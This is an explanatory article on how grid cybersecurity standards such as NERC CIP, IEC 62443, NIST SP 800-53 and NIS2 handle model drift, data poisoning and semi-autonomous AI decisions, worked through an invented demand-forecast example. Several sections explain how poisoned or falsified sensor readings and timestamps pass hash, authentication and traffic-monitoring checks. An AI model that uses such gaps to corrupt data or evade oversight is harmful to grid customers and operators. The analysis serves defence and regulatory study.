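# Cybersecurity compliance and the assurance of AI systems in critical infrastructure: model drift, data poisoning and semi-autonomous decisions

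## Background: security compliance, learned models and the systems that run essential services

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot lose for long without serious harm, such as electricity grids, waterworks, hospitals, railways and ports. United States law defines it as systems and assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. Operators of these systems must follow cybersecurity rules, and many of them now also use machine-learning models to forecast demand, spot failing equipment or advise control-room staff. Compliance depends mostly on whether an operator has done certain things, such as changing a default password or installing a patch, and seldom on how good a model's predictions are.

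An operator can be fully compliant and still have no assurance about a model it uses. Compliance means showing that the operator met stated requirements, usually through records an auditor can inspect. Assurance means justified confidence, based on evidence kept up to date, that a system does its job within stated limits.

### Operational technology and how auditors check it

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a widely used reference from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the protection of any programmable system that interacts with the physical environment or manages devices that do, including building automation and transport systems as well as power plants. According to NIST, all critical infrastructures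 use OT. A draft of the next edition (2026), on which NIST took comments until November 30, 2026, devotes more space to water and wastewater, freight rail, ships and farming, and to the growing links between OT and cloud computing.

OT security has to keep the process in a plant or substation running, whereas office security puts confidentiality first and can tolerate a short outage while staff install an update. Security tools can themselves disrupt that process. SC Media's *How to build an OT security operating model* describes a vulnerability scanner that sets off protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line when they sense a fault. OT equipment also lasts a long time, keeps few logs and offers few chances for patching, according to a 2026 guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners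 Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security*. Much of it still uses old protocols that cannot confirm who sent a message or whether someone altered it on the way, so a model that learns from meter readings may be learning from falsified ones. Secure versions have existed for more than two decades, but cost and complexity have kept many operators from adopting them, according to CISA guidance described in MeriTalk's *CISA Guides OT Operators to Ease Security Costs, Complexity*.

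A security control is a required safeguard, such as limiting access or recording every software change. Suppose a rule requires an operator to remove a departing employee's access within 24 hours. The operator keeps the dated notice from the personnel department and the log entry showing when the account was closed. An auditor compares the two times for a sample of departures and reports any case that took longer than 24 hours. The regulator can then order a remedy or impose a fine. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards and oversees the audits for the grid in the United States and much of Canada, and US law allows fines of more than a million dollars a day for each violation.

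Those audits do not cover every electricity company. NERC's mandatory standards apply to the bulk-power system, roughly the high-voltage network and the generation that keeps it reliable. The statutory definition of that system, which NERC cites in comments to the US Department of Energy, excludes local distribution facilities. A utility that runs only local lines can therefore use a model without a NERC audit. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, observe that many small utilities moved to cloud services quickly for this reason, and suspect the same is true of AI.

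Many of the checks in such an audit are fixed-state checks: someone, or some program, compares a recorded state with an expected one. The list of open network ports should match the approved list. The hash of a file should match the hash on record. (A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file's contents; altering even one character of the file produces a different string, so a match is strong evidence that nobody has touched it.)

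Checks of this kind catch real and common faults. By October 2026 attackers had hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that much of the affected equipment was on the internet when it should not have been, had a default password or none, and shared a network with non-operational systems. Comparing actual settings with required ones finds all of these faults. According to SC Media, compliance validation confirms that controls exist and, under some standards, that they operate effectively, but meeting the threshold does not guarantee that they protect production and safety in the ways that count. The article offers no data for this claim, but it hardly needs any, because an auditor who compares two timestamps to check an account learns nothing about how a pump is running.

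### How a learned model differs from a programmed rule

Conventional control software follows rules that a person wrote. For example, a rule might add 400 MW to yesterday's peak demand if the forecast temperature exceeds 30 °C. An engineer can read that rule, test it at 29 and 31 °C, and know what it will do next year. If the rule is wrong, it is wrong in the same way every time until someone corrects it.

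A learned model contains no such line. Its designers choose a general form, a function *f* with adjustable numbers *w* (the weights, anywhere from a handful to many millions), and a computer searches for the values of *w* that best fit past cases. In a demand forecast, each past day *i* supplies inputs *xᵢ*, such as temperature, weekday and recent consumption, and an outcome *yᵢ*, the peak that actually occurred. Training in its simplest form looks for the *w* that minimises the average squared miss over *n* past days:

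(1/*n*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *f*(*xᵢ*; *w*))²

The model's behaviour comes from its training data, so the same program trained on a different set of days produces a different model. Its errors are statistical. A good forecast misses by some amount nearly every day, so a single miss seldom proves a fault, and the operator needs a run of days to tell whether the misses have kept the size and spread it accepted. Accuracy also depends on whether the link between weather and demand tomorrow resembles the link in the training data, which is outside the software. A model can therefore get worse while every byte of it stays the same. A hash check on the model's file confirms that *w* has not changed but gives no information about *y*.

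Operators accept this because learned models often forecast better. Stewart and colleagues report that neural networks and other machine-learning methods now often outperform the classical statistical models that utilities used for decades. They cite a study in which machine-learning forecasts, combined with live sensor data, cut grid imbalances by up to 30%. That figure is the best case, and the average reduction may be much lower.

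**Model drift** is the loss of a model's accuracy because the world or its inputs have changed since training, while the model's files have not. It affects any model, old or new, fitted to past data. An industry speaker in Verdict describes a traditional model for forecasting demand whose error is growing by hundreds of megawatts and which performs badly on more and more days. Data centres are making demand harder to forecast. Their consumption, as Stewart and colleagues point out, depends on what users and AI systems are computing and has little to do with the weather and the time of day, which load forecasters have always relied on.

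**Data poisoning** is the deliberate corruption of a model's training data to make the model learn what the attacker wants. An attacker can do this without access to the model by altering the readings before training. The operator's own training process then produces the corrupted model and records its hash as the correct one. A broken meter can do similar damage, although its errors are not chosen for their effect.

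**A semi-autonomous decision** is one that an AI system proposes or carries out while a person can still approve, stop or reverse it. Engineers often divide this wide range into levels of autonomy. Stewart and colleagues describe two cases. California's grid operator is piloting an assistant for staff who otherwise sift through outage reports by hand, often under time pressure. At Entergy Louisiana, a utility, a system that monitors smart-meter data reroutes power automatically and has reportedly prevented 536 outages. In the Louisiana case, a person may only be able to reverse a switching operation after it happens, which gives them much less control than approving it beforehand.

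### Security, functional safety and reliability

Engineers and regulators treat security, functional safety and reliability as separate kinds of protection against failure, each with its own rules and specialists. Security deals with deliberate interference. Functional safety covers equipment that must work correctly to prevent injury, such as a valve that relieves pressure in a boiler. The international standard IEC 61508 and related standards require engineers to show that such equipment fails rarely enough. For a grid, reliability means keeping the power on, which requires enough generation and lines to meet demand even after the sudden loss of a large power station.

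If a demand forecast is 700 MW too low on a hot afternoon, the security team has no incident to report because no intruder was involved, and the functional safety team has no failure to investigate because the protective relays all work. Reliability staff will notice that reserves are running short and respond, but their rules cover whether they kept supply and demand in balance, which they may well have done through luck or expensive last-minute purchases. No team is specifically responsible for checking whether the model deserved their trust. Data poisoning makes responsibility even less clear, because the cause is a security matter but the effect shows up in reliability.

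NIST has run into the same division in planning guidance on AI incidents. A technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains, and the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. Guidance that addresses AI inside OT directly is also recent: US and allied agencies issued theirs in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. (Readers of newer US documents will meet the term "super intelligence". An executive order of September 29, 2026 tells federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", for the same technologies.)

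### What grid operators use

The evidence on use comes largely from surveys, which measure different things. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) reports a survey of about 110 experts, just over half from system operators and utilities. Sixty-three percent of respondents considered machine learning important for running the grid, above all for supporting human decisions and for forecasting demand and renewable output. This figure measures opinions about importance, not how many organisations had working systems.

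NERC asked experts more directly about deployment in a white paper published in November 2024. Of the tasks listed, demand forecasting scored highest and generating switching orders scored lowest. Switching orders are the step-by-step instructions crews follow to open and close switches when isolating equipment, and a mistake in one can kill someone. The ranking makes sense, but it is based on only 47 responses from a small circle of experts, and after two years of fast progress in AI it is best read as a record of what they thought at the time.

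Later sources broadly agree. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as a way to improve forecasts and give operators real-time recommendations. In September 2025, Stewart and colleagues found the industry still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation of the grid. *Market Insight*, from the market-research firm Verdantix, similarly reports that adoption is speeding up in forecasting and planning while real-time autonomous control remains limited.

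The newest figures are higher but less precise. In April 2026 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives from 60 investor-owned US utilities. All the utilities were piloting or deploying traditional AI, and 38% were piloting or deploying agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks over several steps, according to T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*. "Piloting or deploying" covers both a trial on one substation and a system that runs the whole network, so the 38% is weak evidence of how many agents control live equipment. Equipment inspection, fault detection and outage management were the most mature uses. In another April 2026 survey, by KPMG, 60% of respondents named load forecasting among the places where AI could help most with grid constraints, more than any other use shown, but this reflects expectations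 rather than current use. Adoption also remains uneven among specialists. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Power Systems Education Using a Hands-On Executable Framework* (2026) reports persistent barriers even for experienced users. None of these surveys can update NERC's ranking task by task. Still, it is fair to treat a demand forecast that feeds advice to a control room as ordinary practice, and an assistant that acts on the advice as a plausible next step.

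### An invented example: one operator's demand forecast

A hypothetical electricity operator serves customers whose demand peaks at 10,000 MW. Each day, a learned model forecasts that day's highest demand. Each month, the operator retrains the model on the latest readings from its feeders, the lines that carry power from substations towards homes and factories.

Before the model went into service, engineers compared its forecasts with actual peak demand. The errors (actual minus forecast) averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 200 MW. The operator also holds enough reserves, spare generation it can call on the same day, to cover a shortfall of 600 MW, or three standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of forecasts fall within 200 MW of the actual peak, and demand exceeds the forecast by more than 600 MW on about 0.13% of days, or roughly once in two years.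 Real forecast errors tend to include more extreme misses than a bell curve allows, such as on days of freak weather, so a prudent engineer would treat once in two years as optimistic.

The margin depends entirely on the forecast error having an average of zero and a spread of 200 MW. These two numbers describe how closely the model's forecasts matched the demand of the operator's customers during the trial, and they are not stored in the model's file. If those customers install air conditioners or a data centre opens, both numbers can change even though the file, its hash and the list of people with access to it have not changed since the audit.

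In this invented control room, the forecast goes to an assistant, a program that compares expected demand with the generation already scheduled and recommends changes, such as starting a gas unit at three o'clock or holding another back. A dispatcher, the person who balances supply and demand, decides on the large changes. The assistant makes small ones itself, and the dispatcher can stop or reverse them. A bad forecast can therefore change a generator's output before anyone has looked at the forecast.

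## What existing security controls check, and what they leave unchecked

An auditor in the invented control room would begin with the computers. The main US security rules for the grid are NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, in place since 2008. ISASecure, a programme that certifies industrial control products, counts about 150 requirement parts in 13 of them. The standards apply to devices, which Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update*, attributes to their basic unit, the "programmable electronic device". Folkerth adds that they rely heavily on guarding the edge of the network. Folkerth sits on the team now drafting new CIP standards but writes in a personal capacity. A learned model is a file of numbers on such a device. Protecting the device helps protect the model, but the CIP standards set no requirement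 for how well the model predicts.

### Which computers the CIP standards cover

Each operator sorts its systems into high, medium or low impact, according to the harm a compromise could do to the bulk electric system, which is roughly everything that runs at 100 kV or above. Large control centres are high impact, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must approve NERC's standards before they become binding. Most systems are low impact and face fewer requirements, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), which approved new rules on who connects to these systems and what they send. Operators will have to authenticate remote users, protect login details in transit and detect malicious communications.

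CIP-002, which governs this sorting, puts control centres that balance at least 3,000 MW of generation in the high category, and the invented operator's would be one of them. But an individual computer is in scope only if its failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. The assistant probably meets that test, since it can order a generator up or down at once. The forecast may not, because an operator that calculates it each morning on an office server could argue that a wrong number does no harm until the afternoon. If an auditor accepted this, the server, the training data and the model would all fall outside the CIP standards. The auditor's decision would depend on how directly the forecast feeds the assistant.

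### What a passing record contains

CIP-007 covers the security of each computer in scope. The operator keeps a documented reason for every open network port. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) gives the purpose of this rule as reducing the attack surface, meaning the places where an intruder could get in. The operator also reviews new patches at least every 35 days, then installs them or writes a plan to reduce the risk. It keeps evidence of malware protection, security logging and password settings. None of these records covers forecast accuracy, so they can all be in order on a day when the forecast is off by 700 MW.

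Changes to those computers fall under CIP-010. The version now in force, CIP-010-4, requires the operator to record a baseline of the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open ports and installed patches. The operator must authorise any change to those items and update the record within 30 days. The list does not mention model weights, so the operator has to decide how to classify them. If it treats them as custom software, it must authorise and record every monthly retraining, but if it treats them as data, the model can change completely without any change to the baseline.

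A revised version, CIP-010-5, will probably leave most retraining outside the rule either way. NERC's *CIP-010-5* drops the baseline and instead requires operators to authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls". FERC approved it and 10 other revised standards on March 19, 2026, in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). They take effect on July 1, 2028, and operators may adopt them earlier, according to the *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards.

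NERC explains the reasoning. Much modern software starts up, patches itself and moves between servers automatically, and keeping a list current within 30 days of each such event does little for security. The drafters therefore wrote an objective and gave examples of what it covers. A user who changes a password is outside the rule, while an administrator who changes the password policy is inside it. New settings for an anti-malware tool are inside, but the tool's regular signature updates, the files that tell it what current malware looks like, are outside, because they do not alter how the control works. Retraining resembles a signature update, in that new data go into unchanged software. A demand forecast is not a security control in the first place, so it is hard to see how retraining one would count. (Approving retrained models is a separate task, which the operator would have to take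 on for its own reasons.)

CIP-010 also requires operators to test certain changes before they go live, but those tests concern the security controls. An operator could install a new version of the numerical library that its model runs on, and the change would pass because the firewall rules and login settings still work. If the new version also rounds differently and moves every forecast by 50 MW, the test would not show it.

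CIP-010-5 replaces the list of software in CIP-010-4 with an objective about security. This makes it less of a checklist, but also moves it further from the behaviour of a model. The common explanation for gaps like this, that security rules are rigid checklists while models keep changing, is therefore only partly right.

CIP-013 requires operators to have a risk-management plan for buying equipment and software. The plan must cover several topics, including how vendors report incidents and disclose known vulnerabilities, and how the operator verifies that software is authentic and unaltered. To comply, an operator needs the plan and evidence that staff followed it. The standard does not cover whether a vendor fulfills its contract. A vendor could therefore deliver a poor forecasting model, correctly signed and with every known vulnerability disclosed, without putting the buyer in violation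 of CIP-013.

CIP-015-1 comes closer to watching behaviour. It requires operators to monitor traffic inside their protected networks, detect anomalies and evaluate them. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* contrasts its behavioural baseline, a picture of normal traffic, with the configuration baseline in CIP-010-4. If a meter that reports every five minutes suddenly contacts an engineering workstation, this monitoring should notice. If the same meter reports 40 MW instead of 50 in the usual format at the usual time, the traffic looks normal. (Operators that use AI to sort the resulting alerts also need an audit trail for that.)

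### Why a matching hash and an authenticated reading are not enough

A hash depends only on the model's file, but the forecast error also depends on local weather and demand. Two utilities in different climates could install the same file and get the same hash but very different forecast errors.

Suppose new data centres push the invented operator's actual demand an average of 300 MW above the model's forecast, while the standard deviation of the errors stays at 200 MW. The model's hash still matches because the model has not changed, but the 600 MW reserve is now only 300 MW, or 1.5 standard deviations, above the average error. If the errors follow a bell curve, demand exceeds the forecast plus the reserve on about 6.7% of days, or roughly one day in 15, compared with once in two years before.

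A hash mismatch also doesn't indicate how accurate the model is. Each monthly retraining produces a new file with a new hash, and the new model may well be better. The check is still worth having because an attacker who can replace the weights doesn't need to tamper with the training data.

Authentication also doesn't check whether a reading is accurate. A device that signs its messages uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the content, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the codes agree, the message came from a holder of the key and nobody changed it on the way. But if a technician enters the wrong scaling factor after replacing a sensor, the device may report 40 MW for a feeder carrying 50 MW. The device signs the message, the codes agree, and the training database receives an authentic but false reading. An attacker who tampers with the sensor gets the same result without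 breaking any encryption.

NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack that uses false timestamps. Phasor measurement units record the angle of the voltage wave at different places, and each reading carries a GPS timestamp so that software can compare them. The false timestamps cause the software that estimates the state of the grid to calculate the wrong angles and trigger unnecessary emergency actions. On a 60 Hz system, the wave turns through 360 degrees 60 times a second, so a clock error of one millisecond shifts the angle by 21.6 degrees. Signing the readings would not prevent this attack if the false time reached the device before it signed them.

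Many readings are not even authenticated. CIP-012 protects data in transit only between control centres, according to NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), a review of whether the CIP standards still give adequate baseline protection. The standard does not cover the links from substations to a control centre, which would carry the invented operator's feeder readings. NERC recommended a study on extending protection to links that depend on outside telecoms companies. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a set of slides from a NERC manager, puts the start of that work in June 2026. Encrypting those links would make poisoning harder for an attacker on the network, but not for one at the sensor.

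### International, federal and European rules

IEC 62443 is the international family of security standards for industrial automation. It works mainly by dividing a plant into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and allowing communication between them only through defined conduits. A passing record would include a diagram of zones and conduits, the list of permitted traffic and a target security level for each zone. The levels run from 1, protection against casual or accidental misuse, to 4, protection against attackers with sophisticated means and extensive resources. These levels work well for deciding how strong a firewall or login should be, but raising the target from level 2 to level 4 does nothing about model drift, because drift involves no attacker.

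Part 3-3 of the series requires a control system to validate the syntax and content of inputs that affect control, and to be able to put outputs into a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. Input validation would stop a feeder reading of minus 5,000 MW, but probably not one that is 8% too low, because feeders carry 8% less power on many ordinary days.

US federal agencies use NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, and companies often adopt it voluntarily. NIST has selected baseline sets of controls from it for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and SP 800-82, its OT guide, adapts the controls to industrial equipment. An assessor looks at documents, interviews staff and tests whether each control works. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. Control SI-17, for instance, requires fail-safe procedures for whatever failures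 the organisation lists. The invented operator could list "average forecast error above 150 MW for ten days" and name a simpler forecast as the fallback. An assessor could then check that the procedure exists and works. But an operator that lists only power loss and communication failure also satisfies SI-17.

The European Union's NIS2 directive leaves even more unspecified. It requires essential and important organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water to take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to their network and information systems, on an all-hazards basis. It names ten areas, including incident handling, business continuity, supply-chain security and procedures for assessing whether the measures work. Member states turn this into national law, so the records an auditor wants differ by country. In principle, an all-hazards duty could cover a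 failing model, but NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Poisoned readings fit that definition. It is much less clear whether the definition covers a model that receives correct data, runs as designed and forecasts badly because customers have changed, at least until a service fails.

NIS2 and SP 800-53 therefore allow operators to check a model's performance, but neither clearly requires it. Much of this gap exists because the rules are meant to keep systems and data secure, and making a rule less prescriptive does not change its purpose.

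The table applies this to the three failures. No cell is marked "caught", which would mean that the control in its usual form would reveal or stop the failure without an additional check by the operator.

| Control family | Model drift | Data poisoning | Semi-autonomous decision nobody reviews in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and authentication (CIP-004, CIP-005, CIP-007; SP 800-53 AC family) | Missed: no intruder is involved | Partly caught: blocks unauthorised edits to stored data, but not false readings from a permitted device | Partly caught: limits which equipment the assistant can command, but not how it uses that permission |
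| Ports, patches and malware protection (CIP-007) | Missed: a fully patched computer runs an outdated model correctly | Partly caught: closes some routes to the training data | Missed: the assistant is approved software |
| Configuration and change control (CIP-010; SP 800-53 CM family) | Missed: the model's file does not change | Partly caught: reveals edits to an approved file, but not corruption before training | Partly caught: can record a change in the assistant's permissions, but not its individual decisions |
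| Supplier controls (CIP-013) | Missed: performance after purchase is outside the requirement | Partly caught: confirms who supplied the model, but not what data the supplier used | Missed: the operator decides how much authority to give the assistant |
| Segmentation and network monitoring (IEC 62443, CIP-015-1) | Missed: traffic stays normal | Partly caught: limits who can reach sensors and databases, but plausible false values pass | Partly caught: blocks commands on forbidden paths, but not bad commands on permitted ones |
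| Input validation and fail-safe procedures (IEC 62443-3-3; SP 800-53 SI-10, SI-17) | Partly caught: works if the operator defines poor accuracy as a failure | Partly caught: rejects impossible values, but not slightly wrong ones | Partly caught: can stop the assistant under conditions the operator has listed |

No control is marked "missed" in the poisoning column because poisoning is an attack, and most of these controls make attacks harder. Together they may stop many attempts. The drift column is nearly empty, and more controls of the same kind would not fill it.

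### NIST's outline for predictive AI

NIST has started to adapt SP 800-53 to AI through a project called COSAiS, which will produce a set of overlays. Each overlay selects existing controls and adjusts them for a particular use. An annotated outline for a January 2026 workshop sketches the overlay for predictive AI, the kind of AI the invented forecast uses (NIST, 2026).

The first use case is predictive maintenance. A model analyses sensor data to predict equipment failures, creates work orders automatically, and learns from the maintenance that was actually needed. This is close to what grid operators do already, and it contains all the ingredients of the three failures: sensor data, repeated updating and an automatic action. It also has a trap of its own. If technicians replace every part that the model flags and record each replacement as needed, the model learns that its warnings were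 right, including the false ones. (The second use case is screening job applicants.)

The outline uses 11 controls as examples. Five are already in the moderate baseline, which NIST assumes the organisation has in place: least privilege, baseline configuration, impact analyses, vulnerability scanning, and automated tools for monitoring. The other six cover threat modelling, quality metrics, reuse of threat information, detecting denial-of-service attacks, preventing data theft, and detecting unauthorised commands. For all 11, NIST added or changed the discussion, the explanatory text that accompanies a control, but left the requirement unchanged. It filled in a parameter only for vulnerability scanning, which should take place at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets.

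Some of the new discussion would still help. NIST's text on baseline configuration covers data pipelines and model files, which would settle the question that CIP-010-4 leaves to the operator. Its text on impact analyses advises organisations to examine how a change affects the model's behaviour, so an operator following it would check for effects like the 50 MW shift from a new numerical library. This is also the only one of the 11 that names drift, as a possible result of a minor configuration change. It does not mention the more common cause, a change in the world while the configuration stays the same.

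The control on quality metrics comes closest to checking accuracy. NIST does not expect an organisation to deploy a model that fails the metrics the organisation has set, and suggests reviewing the model against them periodically. That is close to an acceptance limit, the worst performance at which a model may stay in use. However, NIST's examples are the trust and reliability of the training data and algorithms, as benchmarks for resistance to known attacks. NIST assigns the control to the training and deployment phases but not to maintenance, when drift would appear. The control is also outside the moderate baseline. NIST does recommend monitoring for activity outside performance thresholds under denial-of-service detection, but as a sign of a possible attack.

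This emphasis follows from how NIST builds the overlay. It takes its catalogue of attacks on AI and matches each attack to controls that counter it, and every worked control lists the reference number of at least one attack. Failures that involve no attacker have no reference number, so the overlay can cover them only as a side effect of controls chosen to counter attacks.

The outline lists 48 further controls for possible inclusion, and several bear directly on the table above:

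- provenance, the record of where a component or data came from (SR-04)
- input validation, with enhancements for predictable behaviour when inputs are invalid and for accepting only trusted sources (SI-10)
- output filtering (SI-15) and fail-safe procedures (SI-17)
- continuous monitoring (CA-07) and separate test environments (CM-04(01))
- integrity checks with an automatic response to violations (SI-07(05))

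NIST could fill much of the drift column without adding any controls if it wrote discussion for SI-17 and CA-07 telling operators to treat poor accuracy as a failure condition. It is not known whether NIST will do this. NIST calls the list incomplete and has asked for comments on gaps, including controls that SP 800-53 lacks, so it would be unfair to judge the finished overlay by these examples.

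NIST is late in publishing a fuller draft. It planned to release the first two volumes for comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June, and the whole series in 2027 if resources allow. When NIST last updated the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on October 20, 2026, the page had only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline. That update changed the project's name to COSIS.

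### What NERC plans to change

NERC considered AI when it reviewed the CIP standards. Buchanan quotes a brief that named AI among the emerging risks to evaluate. FERC asked whether it should order a further study of threats to low-impact systems. According to FERC, NERC opposed the study and cited, among other things, the coming Roadmap, which would cover AI.

NERC's risk assessment contains little about AI. Staff began with 34 risks, surveyed the industry in July 2025 and kept 22 for full assessment, scoring each for likelihood, impact and the strength of existing safeguards. NERC ranked the targeting of AI tools 21st of the 22, down from 18th in the 88 survey responses and above only regulatory lag. The table matching risks with possible improvements has one entry for AI, better incident-response playbooks. The final recommendations deal mainly with multi-factor authentication, basic security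 practice, telecoms links and cloud services, and none is specific to AI.

The low rank partly reflects the scoring method. Likelihood depends on documented incidents and known attack techniques, so a new kind of attack scores low until one has occurred. NERC warns that the scores show broad categories of risk, not precise rankings. They also reflect opinion from mid-2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Still, the choice of priorities is defensible, because stolen passwords and unpatched computers have caused many known intrusions, while NERC's AI example is hypothetical. In that example, poisoned data make automatic voltage equipment oscillate until customers lose power.

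NERC's definition of the risk is harder to defend, because it describes only attackers poisoning training inputs. None of the 34 risks covered a model whose performance declines without an attack, or an assistant that acts before a dispatcher can review the action. Respondents could suggest additions, but NERC reports that they raised no materially new category.

Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president quoted by the American Public Power Association, said that the operating environment was evolving faster than the scope and pace of standards development. The main attempt to catch up is a separate project, the "100-series", which would add new CIP standards, written around objectives, alongside the existing ones. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a shift from protecting listed hardware towards showing that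 an operator has achieved defined security outcomes.

According to Folkerth, each operator would write a system security plan explaining how it meets the objectives, and its compliance evidence would show that it carried out the plan. Operators could choose whether to use the new series for each system, but would have to use it for any system with a cloud component. This requirement matters for AI models because NERC names AI among the main areas where cloud services are spreading on the grid.

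A plan of this kind could include an acceptance limit for a forecast, which an auditor could then enforce, but nothing published so far suggests that operators would have to include one. Morgan Lewis's example objectives are restricting access by operational need, protecting configurations that affect security, and ensuring that monitoring works. The firm also expects operators to have difficulty obtaining evidence, since they may need logs and test results that only their cloud provider holds. If the provider also trains the model, the same problem would apply to the training data.

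The 100-series standards are not yet binding. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a vendor's white paper, reports that none had been adopted or approved as of August 2026, though draft language was out for four of them (CIP-102-1, 103-1, 105-1 and 113-1). *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) confirms that the informal comment period closed on August 21. NERC hopes to finish the standards by the end of 2027, after which FERC would still have to approve them.

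### Does following IEC 62443 leave little risk?

Some specialists think the existing controls are enough. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, which develops the 62443 standards, said in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a company following them "should have little risk from embedded AI". The argument is that zones and conduits permit only traffic the company has explicitly allowed, so the network blocks an embedded AI system from communicating outside its zone unless the company has allowed it.

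The same article cites a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. The figures come from company IT, not OT, and they don't show how much the controls would have helped, because we don't know how many organisations that avoided a breach also lacked them. But they fit the claim that familiar weaknesses cause most AI breaches. If a vendor's embedded model tries to send plant data to an outside server, a well-designed conduit will stop it.

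The argument applies less well to the invented operator. The operator must open a conduit for the feeder readings that the forecast needs, and false readings can enter through it too. The assistant must send instructions to generators, and bad instructions can take the same permitted path as good ones. Drift requires no communication, so a model in a sealed zone can still drift as customers install air conditioners. Moving the model to a cloud service weakens the argument further because, as Folkerth notes, perimeter protection does not map well to cloud environments.

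Reynolds was answering a question about security, and the claim is reasonable there if the operator has drawn its zones well, but it does not apply to accuracy or to the assistant's authority. Another specialist in the article, Mike Carr of the security firm Xona Systems, advises companies to isolate AI tools from production equipment and to require human approval of any change the tools recommend for critical infrastructure. Human approval is an extra safeguard that a zone diagram does not provide.

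### Does forecast quality belong to the reliability rules?

A better objection is that security rules were never meant to judge forecasts, and that NERC has other standards for keeping the grid in balance. One of these, the operating standard TOP-010-1(i), requires transmission operators, which run the high-voltage lines, and balancing authorities, which match supply with demand, to have procedures for judging the quality of the real-time data they use. Their criteria must cover, among others, values outside a set range, values not updated on time and values entered by hand. They must also show the dispatcher when data are poor and address the problem with whoever supplies the data.

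TOP-010 also requires transmission operators to set criteria for the quality of the analysis in their real-time assessments, which calculate whether the grid could survive the loss of a line or power station. One criterion might be how far calculated flows may differ from measured ones. This is much closer to checking a model than anything in the CIP standards. If an operator used a learned model in a real-time assessment, TOP-010 would require it to judge the results.

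That duty does not cover the hypothetical forecast, because the analysis requirement applies to transmission operators' real-time assessments, and the forecast predicts the day's peak several hours in advance, for balancing. The data requirement does apply to balancing authorities. It would catch a feeder reading that froze or went out of range, but again not one that is 8% too low.

Two other reliability standards bear on forecasts. MOD-031, a planning standard, allows planners to ask utilities how last year's peak forecast compared with actual demand and how they adjusted their methods. This checks accuracy, but only once a year, and a model that the operator retrains every month could go wrong and recover several times between checks. BAL-001 strictly limits how far, and for how long, supply and demand may diverge, which gives operators a good reason to care about their forecasts. Keeping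 within those limits shows that a utility's forecasting methods and reserves together have worked so far, but forecast errors can use up most of the reserve on many days before the balance fails. Some engineers would still say that no further check is needed, because a utility that keeps the balance has shown that its methods work.

The reliability rules also keep a person in the control room, because PER-003 requires balancing authorities to staff their real-time desks with certified operators. It does not specify how much of an AI assistant's activity an operator must see, or how much time the operator must have to stop the assistant.

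## What the newer AI rules and standards add, and whom they bind

Rules written for AI cover accuracy, training data and human oversight, but most are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is a law, and regulators can fine companies that break it. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The joint guidance that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 is also voluntary.

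### When the AI Act counts an infrastructure system as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under point 2 of Annex III, these include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model in a grid control room is therefore high-risk only if it is a safety component. The Act covers trains and medical devices separately, through the EU product laws listed in Annex I.

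The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, rewrote the definition of that term. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

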